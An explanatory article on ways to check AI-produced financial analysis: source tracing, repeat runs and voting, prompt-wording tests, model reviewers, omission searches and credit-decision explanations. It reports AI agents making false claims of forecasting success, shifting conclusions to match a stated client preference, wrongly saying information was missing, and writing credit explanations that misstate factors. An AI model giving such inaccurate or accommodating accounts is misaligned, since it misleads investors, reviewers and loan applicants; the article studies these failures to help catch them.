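Even advice with no factual mistakes can suit a client poorly. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* reports that the advice from most AI tools sacrificed long-term growth without giving investors much extra protection. The human advice would have left the investor with about £190,300 after a typical fee of 1% a year. The researchers included no fee for the AI advice. If the human adviser had charged more than 1.03% a year, even the most cautious AI portfolio would have left the investor with more.

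## How can a reasoned answer be checked before anyone relies on it?

The most useful check is to compare every input with its source, because wrong data causes more errors in financial work than wrong arithmetic. Recomputing the answer and asking the question again are easier to automate, but both can confirm a wrong answer. Neither reveals what the answer leaves out, so reviewers have to look for omissions separately.

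### Six checks

A reviewer can work through these checks in order.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every input to its source | Invented figures, or a wrong row, year, unit or company | Relevant items that the answer never used |
| Recompute the answer in code | Arithmetic mistakes | Wrong inputs and wrong formulas |
| Test accounting identities | Figures that can't all be true together | Matching figures from the wrong set of accounts |
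| Run the question again | Unstable answers | Mistakes that the model repeats |
| Vary the assumptions | Conclusions that depend on one doubtful figure or on the wording of the prompt | Assumptions that nobody thinks to vary |
| Search for omitted items | Missing debts, contracts and exceptions | Items outside the files that the reviewer has |

Suppose a company's loan agreement caps its net debt at three times its EBITDA. A model calculates a ratio of 2.79 from the accounts, which would mean the company complies. The amounts are in millions of euros.

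| | Model's answer | After the source check |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 480 | 480 |
| Cash | 90 | 40 |
| Net debt | 390 | 440 |
| EBITDA | 140 | 140 |
| Net debt / EBITDA | 2.79 | 3.14 |

Recomputing the model's figures in code also gives 2.79, but checking them against the source shows that the €90m of cash comes from the previous year's column. The company now has only €40m and is in breach.

An accounting identity would also have caught this error:

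*closing cash* = *opening cash* + *net cash flow* = 90 − 50 = 40

But if the model had taken every figure from the parent company's accounts instead of the group's, the identities would still have held, because the parent's accounts balance too.

Varying the inputs shows that the conclusion depends on the cash figure, so that is the first input to check. With EBITDA of €140m, net debt can't exceed €420m, so the company complies only if it has at least €60m in cash.

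Now suppose a note to the accounts lists another €25m loan, which makes the true ratio 3.32. A reviewer who traced the model's three inputs would miss this loan, because the model never used it.

### How often does the answer change?

A model is more likely to give different answers to the same question when the task is open-ended. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran three older OpenAI models 50 times on five finance and accounting tasks. Sentiment labels and yes-or-no classifications were almost perfectly repeatable, but answers to complex tasks varied more.

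Some forecasts are also fairly stable when repeated. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), researchers asked a model for three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses. Differences between the responses accounted for about 96% of the variance in the forecasts, and differences between repeat calls accounted for 4%. The standard deviation between repeats was therefore still about a fifth of the total standard deviation (√0.04 = 0.2).

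Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested financial workflows with 16 runs per condition. At that setting, two small models gave identical output in every run, but GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time. The test looked for exact matches, so some of the differences may have been only in wording.

A stable overall score doesn't show that individual answers are stable. On *QuantEval* (2026), a test of quantitative finance, three models' scores for question answering and reasoning had a standard deviation of less than half a point across three runs. But a model that misses one question in the first run and a different one in the second gets the same score both times.

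Agents that choose their own methods are less consistent. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents simulated datasets, each with 700 months of investment returns and eight possible predictors, and asked them to decide whether they could build a model that forecast returns better than the historical average. Each agent analysed 40 of the datasets three times. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra reached the same conclusion all three times for 70% to 85% of the datasets. The much smaller Qwen3-32B did so for 45% of the datasets with no real predictor and 15% of those with one.

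Researchers disagree about how much this variation matters when they use a model's output as data. Wang and Wang's simulations suggest that statistical conclusions usually hold despite it. Alex Kim argues in a talk abstract that measures from a single run can produce unstable estimates and false findings of significance.

### What does voting gain?

If the runs disagree, a user can take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority of three runs is right with probability:

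*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 9 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |

Voting among several answers from the same model helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. The model's average accuracy doesn't show which questions are which. If a model always gets the same 80 questions out of 100 right and the other 20 wrong, its score will stay at 80% no matter how many answers it generates for each question.

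Taking a majority vote over several sampled answers can lower accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this happened to small models on most of the hard science problems in its test. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, sampling more answers makes that wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

With agents, it may be more useful to treat disagreement between runs as a warning than to take the majority answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which used general questions, taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. A firm could send those questions to a person, though running every question three times triples the computing cost.

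Wang and Wang found that combining three to five runs made outputs on financial tasks much more consistent. Combining runs may also have made sentiment labels more accurate with the newer models they tested.

### When every run makes the same mistake

Repeat runs use the same model and usually the same documents, so they can make the same error for the same reason. For example, a confusing column heading may lead the model to last year's cash balance every time. More votes then produce what *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls "a confident shared error".

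In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), of the asset manager Vanguard, measured how often this happens with financial questions. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from FinQA and from exams for investment professionals. They asked each question in its original form and in variants, for example with the options reordered, the wording changed or irrelevant text added. Answers counted as consistent if they scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical.

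| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistency is a strong warning, because a third of the inconsistent answers were wrong. But 60% of all wrong answers were consistent, and in 77.7% of these cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

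A second model is a limited check because the two models tend to make errors on the same items. They shared 159 consistent errors on the 4,264 items that both answered, compared with about 45 shared errors of any kind expected if their errors were independent.

Faulty answer keys may explain some of these results. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer every time, and the test will count this as a shared, consistent error. FinQA, whose answer key has known mistakes, had the highest share of consistent errors, at 271 out of 327, compared with 248 out of 515 for the easiest exam. The table also counts the same questions many times, so the errors come from far fewer than 1,213 separate questions.

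### Does the conclusion survive a change of assumptions?

Analysts often vary a growth rate or discount rate to see how much a valuation changes. With a language model, they should also vary the wording of the request.

Liu kept the data the same but added one sentence to the agents' instructions, stating either that earlier research had found a real signal or that forecasting was very unlikely to work. The table shows how often each agent concluded that its model would beat the historical average.

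| Agent | Sceptical sentence, % | No added sentence, % | Optimistic sentence, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | 46 | 61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 38 | 59 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34 | 68 | 87 |

Some of Terra's forecasting models exploited repeated sequences in this simulated data. Even when Liu counted those runs in the least favourable way, a 42-point gap remained between the optimistic and sceptical instructions.

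An analyst who mentions that the client already likes a company may get a more favourable answer. It would be sensible to ask again, this time saying that the client dislikes the company. If the conclusion changes to match, the evidence in the documents probably isn't strong enough to support either one.

Telling the agents what standard of evidence to meet also changes the results. In a separate set of 110 datasets with no real predictor, the three agents claimed success in 16% to 44% of cases, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. Liu then told them to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% significance level, after accounting for everything they had tried. False claims fell to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real predictors. In datasets with a weak predictor, Opus claimed success in 45% of cases, down from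 74%, and Sol in 6%, down from 59%.

Liu suggests letting the agent build the forecast, then checking it on data the agent hasn't seen, with a test fixed in advance. This lets the researcher control the standard of evidence and measure how often the test is wrong.

### Can another model do the checking?

In *From Comprehension to Reasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on FinReasoning, a set of Chinese tasks that follow the stages of writing a research report. For one part, they planted one to three errors in long financial texts, such as a misused term, a wrong fact or a gap in the logic. The models had to find the faulty sentence, explain the error and correct it. The table shows average scores out of 100.

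| Planted error | Finding it | Explaining it | Correcting it | Explaining it, judge only | Correcting it, judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 20.6 | 61.1 | 40.9 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| Fact | 40.0 | 63.9 | 54.3 | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| Logic | 21.5 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 62.8 | 62.2 |

The researchers conclude that models can identify errors but struggle to correct them. The scores for explaining and correcting errors differ by 10 to 24 points, but each score averages three measures. Two compare the model's text with a reference text. The third is a rating by a language model acting as judge, which rated the explanations and corrections almost equally. The gap may therefore come largely from how the first two measures compare texts.

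Finding the error was the weakest part for every type, so a model reviewer's report of no errors in a long document is poor evidence that there are none.

Models did better when they had a specific claim and a source to check it against. In another part of FinReasoning, models compared statements with a database of Chinese company and share data, and the eight highest-ranked scored between 85 and 94. FinReasoning also checked whether the model had used the right rows and fields, which catches correct answers that come from the wrong data. A firm could copy this by having a checking model look up each figure separately, instead of asking it whether a memo looks right.

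A model used to review answers also needs to be competent in the subject. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study by Krumdick and colleagues, who had experts mark 1,200 answers to business and finance questions. Without a reference answer, the model judges' marks matched the experts' mainly on questions the models could answer correctly themselves, so they were least useful on the questions where a firm would most need help.

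### Finding what is missing

Checking the figures in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer left out. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested agents on 70 spreadsheet requests that professionals might make. One request was to list the tenancies in a property portfolio where a rent discount was ending or the tenant could end the lease early. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six tenancies, all correct, but missed three others that qualified only because of a break clause. Those clauses were on another tab, where a filter hid one of them.

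A reviewer could have traced all six tenancies on the agent's list to the workbook without learning that three others were missing. The list had perfect precision but only 67% recall, because it included six of the nine tenancies. Running the agent again would have helped only if the new run had opened the other tab.

An agent can also report that information is missing when it isn't. In another task, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready. It said the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification, but another tab did, and that tab showed that only one product had clearance.

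Gemini 4 Argon did best on the benchmark, meeting every criterion in 38.3% of its attempts. The median for the 20 model configurations was 19.3%. The average task had about 11 criteria, and one omission was enough to fail an otherwise good answer. Only six of the tasks came from finance and investing, and Garre and colleagues examined just four failures in detail, so the results don't show how often omissions occur in financial work.

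One suggested check is an exhaustive search. The agent would list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image before answering, compare its answer with each condition in the request, and scan for every entry that fits.

A reviewer can also ask for the items the agent left out. If the portfolio has 40 tenancies and the agent lists six, it should give a reason for excluding each of the other 34. Checking a few of those reasons against the break clauses could have revealed the mistake. This works only if the reviewer has a complete list of tenancies.

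### Does visible reasoning help reviewers?

People don't necessarily catch more errors when they can read the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. Participants were poor at noticing missing steps, and those who agreed and trusted more found fewer errors. This correlation doesn't prove that trust made people careless, since missing an error could also lead someone to trust the answer.

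Long traces are also hard to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described them as repetitive and badly organised, and had trouble following the logic when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some looked first at the overall plan and others at the main assumptions. Many checked steps against outside information, and one wanted a tool that would flag likely errors.

A short table of inputs, with a page reference for each, would probably help a financial reviewer more than a long trace. A bank could test this by giving three groups of analysts the same flawed valuations, one group with the trace, one with the table and one with neither, and counting the errors each group finds. The test should also include some correct valuations, to see whether the analysts reject good work.

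### Can a trace serve as a legal reason?

An auditor using a trace as a record of how a firm reached a decision would also need the prompt, the documents, any code and the exact model version. That version isn't always available. For example, OpenAI supplied GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra to Liu only under undated names, so the models behind those names could change.

When a US lender refuses someone a loan, the law requires it to send an adverse action notice listing the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that these reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision, so a sensible reason that played no part in it isn't enough. A reasoning trace can't establish this by itself, because models often leave out factors that changed their answers.

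Even experts' tests of faithfulness can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues compare several, including two that test a stated reason by removing information. Let *s* be the model's score for refusing the loan:

*sufficiency* = *s*(everything) − *s*(only the stated reason)

*comprehensiveness* = *s*(everything) − *s*(everything except the stated reason)

A good result combines a low sufficiency figure, which means the stated reason alone nearly produces the decision, with a high comprehensiveness figure, which means removing the reason makes a large difference.

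Suppose an applicant has high debt, missed payments and a low income, and the refusal score is 0.90. Debt and missed payments give the model much the same information, while income adds different information.

| Stated reason | Score with only this reason | Score without this reason | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Low income | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

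Debt is the better reason under the sufficiency test, but income is better under the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test depends on what the explanation is for, so a lender should be able to justify the one it uses.

### Language models and credit explanations

Many lenders score applicants with a conventional statistical model and use SHAP or a similar method to estimate each input's effect on the score. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a language model can turn those estimates into an explanation or work out the reasons itself.

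Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, used loans from the American company LendingClub and two scoring models with 24 inputs. They first gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct ranking of the inputs and asked them to reproduce it. The only mistake in 3,000 outputs was in the name of an input, where Claude wrote "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years".

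The language models did much worse without the ranking. They were given the applicant's details, the predicted risk and the loan's outcome, and had to name the four most important inputs. The table shows the average share they got right.

| Language model | Simpler scoring model, no examples | With two examples | More complex scoring model, no examples | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
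| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would get 16.7% right on average, so three of the six results without examples were worse than chance. The language models probably named factors that usually matter in lending, whether or not this scoring model relied on them.

Copying a list is also easier than writing an explanation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave Phi-2, a small language model, the four main factors behind each credit score and asked for a two- or three-sentence explanation. One case they examined closely involved an applicant who earned $92,000, wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and had a 94% predicted chance of default.

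Phi-2's explanation listed the applicant's age, income and venture plans as increasing the risk. According to the estimates, all three had lowered it, and age wasn't among the four factors supplied. The explanation left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor.

This is one case with a small, old language model, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models would at least name the right factors, but the study asked only for a ranked list of names. It didn't test whether a model would correctly describe the direction of each factor's effect.

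Pratama and Tseng recommend automatically checking that every explanation names only factors from the supplied list, gives the right direction for each, and includes the largest one. If an explanation fails, the lender should use a fixed template instead. Each of the three checks would have caught a fault in Phi-2's explanation.

These checks are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. In the same study, eight of the ten most important inputs overall were the same under SHAP and a similar method called LIME, but their order differed. LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP.

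An explanation can also match the scoring model and still mislead the applicant. In Pratama and Tseng's study, previous defaults had almost no direct effect on the scores, because the model relied on a loan grade that already took them into account. A notice that listed the grade and omitted the defaults would describe the model accurately but wouldn't tell the applicant what had lowered the grade.
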